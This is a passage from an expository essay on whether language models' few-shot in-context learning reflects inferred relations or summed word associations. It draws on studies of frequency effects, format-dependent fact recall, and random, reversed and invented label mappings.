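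There is also evidence that language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, if a learner generates further examples from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its predictions shouldn't drift on average, because the added examples contain no new information. A model whose predictions do drift isn't a consistent Bayesian, but it might still select a relation and apply it with badly calibrated weights.

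### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction between task recognition and task learning into something measurable. A model that only recognises a task identifies it from the inputs and the outputs as two separate collections, so it doesn't matter which output stands next to which input:

$$p\bigl(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\bigr)=p\bigl(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\bigr)$$

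In task recognition, film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" can be enough for a model to identify the task as sentiment classification, even if the labels are assigned at random. In task learning, the model needs the pairing of inputs and labels to learn a new mapping. Pan and colleagues test for recognition by drawing the demonstrated labels at random. They test for learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, and they change the assignment for every prompt because even "0" is associated more with "negative" in training text.

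This definition of recognition is narrower than picking out a relation known from training. For example, one prompt could pair each of the twelve months with the next month, and another could pair each with the previous month. Both relations are familiar, and the two prompts have the same inputs and outputs. Only the pairing shows which relation is meant, so a model that ignored it would have to treat the two prompts alike.

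A model could recognise or learn a task with or without inferring a function. It could recognise capitals as the topic and become more likely to produce their names, or it could recognise the relation "capital of" and apply it. It could learn to label certain film reviews "7" by forming a rule, or by copying the label of the most similar review in the prompt. Pan and colleagues warn that apparent task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the new pattern to concepts from its training.

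Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, describe a third possibility between recognition and learning. The model might chain together familiar tasks into an unfamiliar one. In a chain, the output of one task becomes the input of another:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_1(y\mid z)\,p_2(z\mid x)$$

A prompt such as "France: SIRAP, Japan: OYKOT" may never have appeared in training, but a model could still continue the pattern by naming a country's capital, $z$, then reversing $z$ and writing it in upper case.

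Li and colleagues derived a different prediction from each of the three possibilities. If a model can only select tasks from its training, it should do no better than chance when an arbitrary rule changes all the answers in a familiar task. If it has acquired a general learning procedure, it should handle altered questions as well as altered answers, because it can learn the rule in either case. If it chains familiar tasks, altered answers should be easier than altered questions, because it can solve the original task and then translate the result. Altered questions would prevent it from recognising the original task.

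Other researchers look for recognition inside the model. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the prompt "Word: Germany Label: Berlin Word: Japan Label:" and checks whether "Berlin" triggers the word "capital". This is a sign of recognition, but it fits the association account equally well, because "Berlin" and "capital" often occur together. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training and that in-context learning was poorer when the competition was stronger, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

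### A predictor with no relation in it

The association account also needs an exact form. An additive scorer gives each possible answer the score

$$\text{score}(y)=a(x,y)+b(D,y)$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the answer is tied to the query and $b$ how strongly the demonstrations favour it. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score, as in the bag-of-words model. But $b$ can be more sophisticated than anything in that model. It can take account of word order and of which words are paired. It could even depend on whether the demonstrations show "next month" or "previous month". Its one limitation is that it has to raise or lower a given answer by the same amount for every query.

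An example with invented numbers shows how much such a scorer can do. Suppose the query is Turkey, and its associations with Istanbul, Ankara and lira have strengths of 60, 30 and 10. The demonstrations are capitals, which multiply these strengths by a priming factor. This scorer is additive because multiplying strengths is the same as adding their logarithms.

| Answer | Pair strength | Priming | Product | Probability |
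|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 60 | 1.5 | 90 | 60% |
| Ankara | 30 | 2 | 60 | 40% |
| lira | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |

The scorer answers "Istanbul", the mistake one would expect from word association. If Ankara's priming rises from 2 to 5, its product becomes 150 and Ankara wins with 62 per cent, though the scorer contains no representation of "capital of". Demonstrations such as "Australia: Canberra" and "Brazil: Brasília" might have this effect if Ankara appears with such cities in text about governments and embassies more often than Istanbul does. The Bayesian model also moved from uncertainty to a clear preference for Ankara when the prompt included Canberra, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which of the two processes produced the change.

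The class of additive scorers includes a method that does use what a pair of words has in common. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that solving analogies by vector offsets is equivalent to adding and subtracting three word similarities. With vectors of equal length, and France and Paris as the example, the offset method picks the word $y$ that maximises

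$$\cos(y,\text{Peru})+\cos(y,\text{Paris})-\cos(y,\text{France})$$

The similarity to Peru is the $a$ term, and the other two similarities make up the $b$ term. The difference between Paris and France may be a fair representation of "capital of", but the method combines it with the query only by addition.

So a model may still represent the relation even if an additive scorer can reproduce its result. A result that no additive scorer can reproduce is more informative because it rules out both summed associations and simple offsets. Language models may also be partly additive, as studies of how they recall facts have found, so additive scoring is a serious candidate explanation for their results.

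### What addition cannot do

A task that no additive scorer can solve needs two relations that share their outputs, such as the next and previous day of the week. The demonstrations can use months, either "March: April, June: July" for the next item or "April: March, July: June" for the previous one. The two sets contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model would respond to them identically. The test then queries all seven weekdays after each set, with the demonstrations unchanged.

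Write $D_+$ for the demonstrations of "next", and $n(x)$ and $p(x)$ for the days after and before $x$. To answer correctly, the scorer must prefer the next day to the previous day for every query:

$$a(x,n(x))+b(D_+,n(x))>a(x,p(x))+b(D_+,p(x))$$

Add up the seven inequalities. Each weekday is the next day exactly once, so the $b$ terms on the left add up to the total of $b(D_+,y)$ over all seven days. Each weekday is also the previous day exactly once, so the $b$ terms on the right have the same total. They cancel, leaving

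$$\sum_x\bigl[a(x,n(x))-a(x,p(x))\bigr]>0$$

With demonstrations of "previous", the same steps show that this sum must be negative. But the sum contains no $D$, so it has the same value in both tasks. Therefore, no additive scorer can get all the weekdays right in both tasks.

The Bayesian model avoids this difficulty because it multiplies the probability of a relation by the probability of an answer given both the relation and the query. If the demonstrations make "next day" nearly certain, the model predicts Tuesday for Monday and Wednesday for Tuesday. The demonstrations change the effect of the query, which cannot happen in an additive scorer.

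The proof only rules out a perfect score. An additive scorer with freely chosen numbers can get 13 of the 14 answers right. To do so, it would have to favour Friday most after "March: April, June: July", followed by Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday and Sunday, and use the opposite order after the reversed pairs. Ordinary text gives no reason for such preferences, but a high but imperfect score wouldn't strictly refute additivity.

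A stricter test doesn't depend on perfect accuracy. For each weekday, the experimenter takes the logarithm of the ratio of the next day's probability to the previous day's, and adds the seven results. An additive scorer must produce the same total after both sets of demonstrations. A model that applies the demonstrated relation should produce a positive total after the "next" demonstrations and a negative total after the "previous" ones.

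To check whether another pair of relations works as a test, we can draw an arrow from the first relation's answer to the second's for each query on which they disagree. The pair works if the arrows form a loop, because then no additive scorer can handle both relations, by the same cancellation as with the weekdays. If there is no loop, we can rank the words so that every arrow points upwards. An additive scorer can then handle both relations if the two candidate answers have equally strong ties to the query, the first relation's demonstrations favour low-ranked words, and the second's favour high-ranked words.

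For weekdays, the arrows form a loop from Sunday to Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, Monday, Wednesday, Friday and back to Sunday. For "largest city of" and "capital of", one arrow runs from Istanbul to Ankara and another from Sydney to Canberra, but they don't connect, so there is no loop. Capitals and currencies don't form a loop either. Factual relations are therefore hard to diagnose from behaviour, because an additive scorer with suitable numbers could match even a model that switched perfectly between capitals, largest cities and currencies.

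Many ordered lists have the same weakness. Hendel and colleagues' tasks include finding the next and previous letters of the alphabet. An additive scorer could handle both, apart from any wrap-around from Z to A, by favouring later letters for the first task and earlier letters for the second. A list of presidents would be no better, since every pair would go from an earlier president to a later one.

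Asking a model to swap countries and capitals in some prompts and copy them in others creates a loop. Swapping turns "France" into "Paris" and "Paris" into "France", while copying leaves both unchanged. The loop runs from France to Paris and back, so no additive scorer can do both tasks. But a model could do both by switching copying on and off and using ordinary word association for the swaps. Success would prove that the demonstrations and the query interact, but it would be little evidence that the model inferred "capital of".

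Tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse also cause problems for experiments that transplant vectors between prompts. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that such a vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the original ones. In their simplified transformer, a single demonstration can only yield a rank-one matrix $W$ as an estimate of the relation, so every output of $W$ is a multiple of one fixed vector. If $Wx=y$ and $Wy=x$, then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of that vector, so $y=kx$ for some number $k$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $k^2$ and must return $x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore swap two words only if their vectors are identical or exact opposites.

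If the conjecture is right, a transplanted vector should fail on a prompt whose examples capitalise some letters and put others in lower case, even if the model does well with the full demonstrations. That failure would then mean that one vector couldn't hold the whole relation, but the model might still represent it some other way.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

Several obvious experiments separate the two explanations less clearly than they seem to. Shuffling the answers, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris", leaves the words in the prompt unchanged, so the predictions of a model that only adds up word associations should barely change. But the predictions of a model that recognises "capital of" from a group of countries and a group of capitals might not change either. Only a model that infers the relation from how the examples are paired should do worse.

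Reversing the relation has a different problem. "Paris: France, Tokyo: Japan, Lima:" uses the same associations as the original prompt, and PMI gives Peru and Lima the same value in either direction, but the competing answers change because Lima's other associates are not Peru's. The reverse of a function also may not be a function. When Linzen reversed the analogy questions about American cities and their states, the offset method's accuracy fell from 69 to 17 per cent, which he suggests is because many cities share a state. Chicago is in only one state, but Illinois has many cities, so a fair test needs a one-to-one relation.

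Interventions inside the model can be just as ambiguous. In one of Hendel and colleagues' designs, the prompt demonstrates one task, such as naming the next letter. The experimenter then inserts a vector from another task with the same kind of input, such as capitalising letters. If the answer follows the inserted vector, that vector has overridden the demonstrations, but perhaps only by favouring capital letters in general. Replacing Peru with Kenya inside the model should also produce "Nairobi" on either account. The accounts differ on whether the effect of this replacement depends on the demonstrations. In an additive scorer, the score of "Nairobi" relative to "shilling" changes by the same amount whether the examples are capitals or currencies.

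The table gives the predictions for eight tests. The association column assumes an additive scorer whose ties come from co-occurrence.

| Test | Example | Association account | Function account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pairs | A country that seldom appears near its capital | Accuracy falls as the pair becomes rarer | Accuracy stays high if the model has stored the fact |
| Strong rival associate | Turkey, with Istanbul as the rival | Istanbul wins unless the examples prime Ankara enough | Ankara wins once the examples exclude "largest city of" |
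| Switched relation | Weekdays after "next month" or "previous month" | The summed preference for the next day stays the same | The summed preference changes sign |
| Shuffled answers | "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:" | Little change | Little change under task recognition, more errors if the model reads the pairs |
| Invented mapping | One made-up label for European countries, another for Asian ones | The same label wins for every new country | Recognition alone fails, task learning gives the right label |
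| Reversed relation | "Paris: France, Tokyo: Japan, Lima:" | Correct if Peru outscores Lima's other associates | Correct if the model can retrieve the fact in that direction |
| Transplanted relation signal | A vector from "next month" prompts, inserted after a weekday | The same words gain for every weekday | Tuesday gains after Monday, Wednesday after Tuesday |
| Swapped input | Kenya replaces Peru inside the model | Kenya's associates gain equally after either set of examples | Nairobi gains most after capitals, "shilling" after currencies |

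## Whether success depends on how often the words occur together

One argument for the association account starts from word counts:

1. Language models complete a pair correctly more often when its two words appear together more often in the training text.
2. A model that had inferred "capital of" would apply it equally well to common and rare pairs.
3. So the model has not inferred "capital of".

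Researchers have good evidence for the first premise. The second is doubtful, because a model can apply "capital of" only to countries whose capitals it has stored. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", a model may infer the relation "capital of" with equal confidence whether the query is Peru or Burkina Faso, but still miss "Ouagadougou" because that fact was rare in its training data.

The premise is defensible if limited to facts that the model has stored equally well. This is hard to check, because a model can store a fact so weakly that the right city is its most probable answer in one prompt but not in another. Frequent exposure may also help a model learn to compute a relation in a uniform way. A frequency effect therefore favours the association account only if it remains among equally well-stored facts.

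### Llama 2 and the capitals that are not the largest city

Wibisono and Wang measured Llama 2's drop from 96 to 58 per cent, after six demonstrations of capitals, using the 160 countries that had more than a million people in 2022. The capital is the largest city in 129 of these countries but not in the other 31. Wibisono and Wang generated 1,000 random prompts, 500 with a query from each group, and repeated the experiment with the 50 US states.

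| Query | Places in the group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Country, capital is not the largest city | 31 | 0.58 |
| Country, capital is the largest city | 129 | 0.96 |
| State, capital is not the largest city | 33 | 0.69 |
| State, capital is the largest city | 17 | 0.84 |

The number of prompts makes these figures look more precise than they are. With 500 prompts spread over 31 countries, each country appears about 16 times, and a model that gets a capital wrong once will probably get it wrong every time. If we count places instead of prompts, the gap between the two groups of countries is about 12 of the 31, which is unlikely to be chance, while the gap between the states is two or three of the 17, which could easily be chance.

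Wibisono and Wang didn't count how often each city appears with its country, and population is a rough substitute for that count. Washington is smaller than New York and Beijing is smaller than Shanghai, but news about the American and Chinese governments constantly mentions both capitals, so a model relying on association could get them right. Other capitals in the group, such as Dodoma in Tanzania, are both obscure and smaller than another city in their country. We can't tell from the experiment whether Llama 2 fails because the capital is rarely mentioned or because a larger city is mentioned often.

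They also didn't check which capitals Llama 2 could name when asked directly, so some of its failures may only reflect missing facts. They report accuracy but don't list the wrong answers, which would have been informative. "Sydney" for Australia would fit word association, but it would also fit a model that still gave weight to both "capital of" and "largest city of". "Wellington", the capital of a neighbouring country, would suggest that the demonstrations had made capitals likely but the model couldn't retrieve the right one.

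A better experiment would first ask the model directly for each country's capital and keep only the countries it gets right. It would then compare countries that appear about equally often with their capitals but differ in how often they appear with their largest non-capital city, and record each wrong answer. If the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs disappeared among the countries kept, this would suggest that frequency matters because it affects which facts the model learns. If the model knew that Ankara is the capital of Turkey but still answered "Istanbul" after six examples of countries and their capitals, the examples would have failed either to establish that the task was to name capitals or to outweigh the association between Turkey and Istanbul.

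### Frequency effects when the question names the relation

Larger studies have counted words in the training text. Most of their prompts state the relation in words, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. If frequency has the same effect on those prompts, a frequency effect in few-shot prompts is weak evidence that the model failed to infer the relation.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested several families of models on the questions, showing them four example questions with answers before each one. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 per cent of the TriviaQA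 questions when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did.

The number of documents that mention both names mattered more than how well known either name was. Counts of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also correlated with accuracy across all the questions, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents. To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers looked at how well people answered a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so their scores show that the answers were easy to look up, not that they were easy to remember.

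To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a collection of web text. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70 per cent or so of the text. The second model did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents. On rare questions the two models differed little, because the first already did badly.

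The deleted documents contained facts as well as word pairs. When the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents, one for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent gave enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent gave some relevant information. A more informative test would delete only the documents that state the fact and keep the roughly 40 per cent that only mention both names. If accuracy did not fall, word association would be the better explanation.

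Wrong answers offer another way to separate the two. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) examined the wrong answers of GPT-J, which was trained on a public 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. They tested GPT-J and three smaller models on facts from 41 relations, using unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". For comparison, they built a predictor that picks the candidate word that appears with the subject in the most documents. When they limited the candidates to words that are correct answers for some subject under the same relation, this predictor got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J.

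That predictor is an additive scorer with perfect priming, since it considers only candidates in the output set and chooses among them by co-occurrence counts. For factual relations, then, word association alone can match the accuracy of a model from 2021.

GPT-J may work differently from a predictor that follows the counts, even though the two are equally accurate. Such a predictor errs only by choosing a word that shares at least as many documents with the subject as the right answer does. Kang and Choi found that in 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, the word it chose shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. For example, it said that the film director Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo, when he died in Kyoto. Tokyo shares 43 documents with his name, and Kyoto shares 14. The other 62 per cent of errors need a different explanation.

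The share of such errors rose from 15 per cent when the right answer ranked around second among the words that occur with the subject to 95 per cent when it ranked near the bottom. Part of this rise is arithmetic, since a lower-ranked answer has more words above it that the model could wrongly choose. But the errors about Abe and others like him matter for few-shot prompts, because GPT-J chose the city that occurred more often with the person's name even though the words "died in" made the relation explicit. Llama 2 could make the same kind of mistake after six demonstrations of capitals even if it had identified the relation perfectly.

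The same result could also support the association account. The words "died in" might only make place names more likely, just as a list of capitals might only make capitals more likely. The model would then not be using the relation even when the prompt states it. Kang and Choi's data can't rule this out, but they do show that the bias affects factual recall in general, not only in few-shot prompts.

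The effect remained after Kang and Choi trained the models further on 70 per cent of the facts. All the models except the smallest memorised most of these facts, and the ones they still missed tended to be those whose words rarely appeared together in the Pile. Accuracy also rose with co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use counts from the Pile because these models' training text is unpublished.

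Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested whether the link between accuracy and word counts weakens as models grow. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. For each pair of related phrases in a question and its answer, they divided the number of documents containing both by the number containing the question's phrase. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers with higher ratios. The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, weaker for an exam covering many subjects, and not significant for translation. Larger models did better on every kind of task, but TriviaQA was the only one where their probabilities followed the counts more closely as they grew.

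Wang and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that finds the longest string in the Pile matching the end of the prompt and predicts what comes next from the text that follows that string. Counts of how often phrases occur together anywhere in a document explained the models' output better. This is evidence against the narrowest version of the association account, in which a model repeats fixed strings such as "Paris, France". But the correlation with these counts covers only the probabilities of correct answers, so it would also be high if models stored facts better after seeing them in more documents.

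Later work on open models supports the same conclusion. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) report in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked how well OLMo-7B recalled facts in several languages during training, and found that a fact's frequency largely predicted whether the model could recall it. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a related bias when models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models made more errors when frequency patterns gave little help or favoured the wrong answer, and further training on such judgements strengthened the bias.

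### Facts that a model can use only in some forms

A model might be able to produce "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is" but not after "Peru:", so treating facts as either stored or not stored, as we have so far, may be too simple. If so, frequent facts would have a further advantage, because they appear in more phrasings and a model could produce them from more kinds of prompt.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, studied this by training existing models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. Some models were trained on ten direct phrasings of each fact. Others were trained on passages that gave the fact indirectly, for example by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then saying that the capital of Andoria is the green one.

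After training, the researchers measured two ratios:

$$\text{comparison}=\frac{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{another city}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}$$

$$\text{negation}=\frac{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

If a model has learned the fact, both ratios should be well above 1. If it has learned only that the words go together, the comparison ratio should be high but the negation ratio should be close to 1, since "Andoria", "capital" and "Copperton" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Indirect passages produced ratios well above 1 on both measures, but direct statements produced a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1.

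The models also answered several kinds of question about the facts. A reverse question gives the animal and asks for the city. A comparison question might ask which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. A two-step question asks which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The figures are percentages of correct answers after five examples.

| Question | Llama 3 8B, direct text | Llama 3 8B, indirect text | Gemma 7B, direct text | Gemma 7B, indirect text |
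|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reverse | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Comparison | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-step | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better after direct statements, scoring 42.5 per cent on multiple choice and 35.0 per cent on two-step questions. A model can therefore answer plain questions perfectly and still barely be able to use that knowledge for anything else.

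Zhang and colleagues then reset the weights to their old values, a few layers at a time. In models trained on direct statements, answers to plain questions depended mostly on changes in the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. In models trained on indirect passages, both depended on the lowest third. When they reset the upper two thirds of the 8-billion-weight model and trained it again on the same direct statements, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent. They conclude that models store co-occurrences and facts in different places, and that learning the co-occurrence first can block learning the fact.

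The two texts may differ less cleanly than the paper's terms suggest. The indirect text includes other cities at random to hide which one belongs to Andoria. If those cities change from passage to passage, Copperton is still the city that appears most often with Andoria, so the co-occurrence is weakened but not removed. The indirect text also gives the model practice at two-step questions, because it links a city to a colour and the colour to a country. The study covers only further training on a small set of facts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that models may learn common facts properly in their original training simply because the text states those facts in enough different ways.

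The scores on reverse questions bear on what Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". This is hard to explain if models store facts as co-occurrences, which are the same in both directions. A fact that a model can recall in only one direction is more like a habitual phrase, or a function that the model can apply but not invert. Few-shot prompts about capitals only require going from country to city, so a model could infer "capital of" and still have the reversal curse. The curse may also depend on the training text, since Llama 3 8B answered almost all of Zhang and colleagues' reverse questions correctly after training on indirect passages.

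Elhelo and colleagues looked for a similar dependence on form in facts that models learn during ordinary training. They followed 230 facts, a fifth of them about capitals, through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B and tested each fact in six formats, including an open question, a multiple-choice question and an unfinished sentence. If the model keeps one store of facts for all formats, it should be able to retrieve a fact in every format it has mastered once it can retrieve that fact in one of them. This prediction failed in 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of a fact and a format. In a model with 32 billion weights, it failed in 50.3 per cent.

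Facts carried over to some formats better than others. For multiple choice, 72.3 per cent of the tested facts appeared by the predicted time, compared with 49.7 per cent for open questions and 31.9 per cent for unfinished sentences, the format most like a few-shot prompt. The selection of facts probably lowers this last figure. The study leaves out facts that first appeared in the format under test, and unfinished sentences were among the first formats the model mastered, so the remaining facts are mostly ones it learned to use in another format first.

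The overall failure rates may also overstate the separation. A format counted as mastered once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may reflect poor skill with the format rather than a missing fact. A separate analysis avoids such cut-offs by splitting the variation in the log-probability of the right answer into parts due to the fact, the format, and the interaction between them. If the model had a single store of facts, there should be no interaction. In the final model, the interaction accounted for 23 per cent of the variation and the fact for 35 per cent. A model that can retrieve a fact in one format is therefore more likely to retrieve it in another, though this is far from certain.

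Elhelo and colleagues also found small sets of attention heads and MLP units that matter for one fact in one format. In tests on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. Models depended less on any one set when they wrote out some reasoning before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off a set cut accuracy on the countries of landmarks by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

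If a model's knowledge depends this much on format, asking for each capital in plain words is not a sufficient check in an experiment like Wibisono and Wang's. Llama 2 might answer "What is the capital of Turkey?" correctly but fail to retrieve "Ankara" after "Turkey:", even if it had inferred the relation from the demonstrations. The check would need to keep the list format and name the relation in a heading, as in "Capital cities. Turkey:". If the model got a country right under that heading but wrong after six demonstrations, that would be much better evidence that the examples had failed to convey the relation.

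## What happens when the examples are changed

If a model infers a relation from its demonstrations, demonstrations of a different relation should change its answer. One early result suggested that they make little difference. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues randomly labelled the demonstrations for classification tasks, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". According to Li and colleagues' summary, this hardly affected performance.

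This result is consistent with task recognition, in which the model identifies the task without using the pairing of inputs and labels. Theoretical work also supports this explanation. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) calculated how many demonstrations a model needs to be probably approximately correct, a standard criterion for learning. They assumed that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks. Under mild further conditions, a modest number is enough, even though a few-shot prompt looks very different from the training text. They conclude that in this setting the model is identifying a task more than learning one.

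### Random labels and reversed labels

A model could use the pairing of inputs and labels and still produce the random-label result. When a task has two labels, about half of the random ones are still correct. Suppose a model weighs the usual meaning of the labels against the reverse, and allows for some errors in the labels under either. Each correct label is evidence for the usual meaning, and each wrong one is equally strong evidence for the reverse. If the two kinds balance, the model keeps its initial preference for the usual meaning and answers as though the labels were correct.

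Reversing all the labels is a better test because every demonstration then supports the reversed labelling. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models follow reversed labels. According to Štefánik and Kadlčík (2023), in *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, smaller models did so less, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the models relying too heavily on what the label words mean. Yoo and colleagues had already found cases in 2022 where correct labels matter.

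An additive scorer can't follow reversed labels, for the same reason that it can't switch between next and previous weekdays. The demonstrations shift its preference for "positive" by the same amount for every review, so they can't change which of two reviews is more likely to get that label. If half the reviews are good and half are bad, an additive scorer that classifies them all correctly after ordinary labels can get at most 50 per cent right after reversed ones, by giving every review the same label. On such a set, no additive scorer can average more than 75 per cent over the two conditions.

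Štefánik and Kadlčík point to another weakness in the early experiments. Demonstrations picked at random may contain nothing useful for the query, even when their labels are correct. If the query requires understanding a double negative, such as "it would not be unexpected", three examples about cats and dogs don't help. Štefánik and Kadlčík therefore compared random demonstrations with ones that needed the same reasoning as the query, such as another double negative. They used four sets of questions and up to 13 models, the largest being GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

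On each of the four sets, at least one model did significantly better with the matched demonstrations, so they contained useful information. But no model improved on all four, and some did worse. InstructGPT improved only on the set that tests logical concepts. Models with up to 3 billion weights improved slightly more often than larger ones, although two model families didn't fit this pattern. This may be because larger models rely more on what they have memorised. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

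### Why two labels are a poor guide to 200 capitals

We can learn less from classification experiments about how models complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" than it seems. A prompt about film reviews shows both possible answers, even after the labels are randomised, so the model only has to decide which one goes better with the new review. Word association is often enough for that. The capitals prompt doesn't contain "Lima", so the model has to supply it.

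Randomising the answers also damages the two kinds of prompt to different degrees. With two labels, half of the demonstrations stay correct on average. If an experimenter draws each answer at random from 200 capitals, only one demonstration in 200 is correct on average, so about 95 per cent of prompts with ten demonstrations contain no correct pair.

The third difference is that reversed labels determine the answer for new inputs. A model that has inferred that "positive" means "negative" can label any review. But "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris" doesn't indicate which wrong capital should go with Peru, so "Lima" might be the best guess whether or not the model used the pairs.

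A fair equivalent of reversed labels would need a rule that assigns every country a specific wrong capital. For example, the answer could be the capital of the next country in alphabetical order. The prompt would then be "France: Libreville, Japan: Amman, Peru:", using the capitals of Gabon and Jordan, and the correct answer would be "Manila", the capital of the Philippines. A model that answered "Manila" would have to be using the pairs. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have inferred the rule but failed to work out which country comes next alphabetically.

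Li and colleagues found some evidence that the number of labels matters. They gave the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 32 demonstrations, each pairing a category name with an arbitrary word. The query was a category name that had already appeared in the prompt, so the model only had to find it and copy its partner. They compared 500 random mappings with 500 mappings of each of three kinds that were more natural. They measured accuracy by average F1 score, which gives every category equal weight.

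| Partner word | Two sentiment labels | News topics | DBPedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 93.2 | 93.8 | 59.8 |
| Antonym | 97.0 | 99.9 | 84.5 |
| Keyword | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Synonym | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |

DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, has many more categories than the other two. Random partners lowered the score only a little when there were few labels, but on DBPedia it fell to about 60. This may be partly because 32 demonstrations spread over more categories show each pair fewer times. The prompts still contained enough information, because a simple linear model trained on the same examples scored 99.9.

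The association account predicts the advantage of synonyms and keywords because those pairs are already linked in the training text. The function account predicts it too, because "synonym of" is a familiar relation and a random list of pairs is not.

### Labels that mean nothing

Invented mappings avoid this ambiguity because a model can't have learned the answers in training. Li and colleagues used them to test whether models select a familiar task, apply a general learning procedure, or chain familiar tasks.

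The researchers first replaced the labels of two sets of reviews and one set of news stories with arbitrary words, keeping the replacement consistent within a prompt. The largest Llama 2 was close to chance with few demonstrations, but its F1 score rose above 80 per cent as the number grew. On one of the review sets and on the news stories, it eventually did as well as with the ordinary labels. The smallest version, with 7 billion weights, was also well above chance with 32 demonstrations. Neither selecting from a fixed list of familiar tasks nor additive scoring can explain these results, because nothing in the training text ties good reviews to the arbitrary word that stands for "positive" in a particular prompt.

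In the second test, the researchers kept the labels the same and altered the inputs, including headings such as "Review", by a fixed scheme. Llama 2 now scored at or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as it could take in. For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each label, on the same altered examples. It scored about 50 per cent, against 41 per cent for random guessing, and improved steadily with more examples.

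Li and colleagues take the difference between the two tests as evidence against a general learning procedure, which should have worked on both. This is less conclusive because the regression beat guessing by only nine points, so the altered text was hard to learn from by any method. The stronger evidence is that the regression kept improving with more examples, while Llama 2 did not.

The remaining explanation is that the model chains familiar tasks, first classifying the review and then translating the label. If so, it should do best on the altered labels whose word mapping it can also learn separately. Across the 500 random mappings, the correlation between success on the altered labels and success on the word mapping alone was between 0.34 and 0.42, so the second accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the first. Some of that shared variation could come from words that are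 hard to produce in any prompt.

Li and colleagues also showed how an arbitrary mapping might be built from familiar steps. They took a synonym of a synonym, and so on, to get from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or". Llama 2 learned such mappings with scores above 90 per cent, and did worse as the chains became longer. This suggests that a mapping is harder to learn when it is further from a familiar meaning, but it doesn't show that the model goes through the intermediate synonyms.

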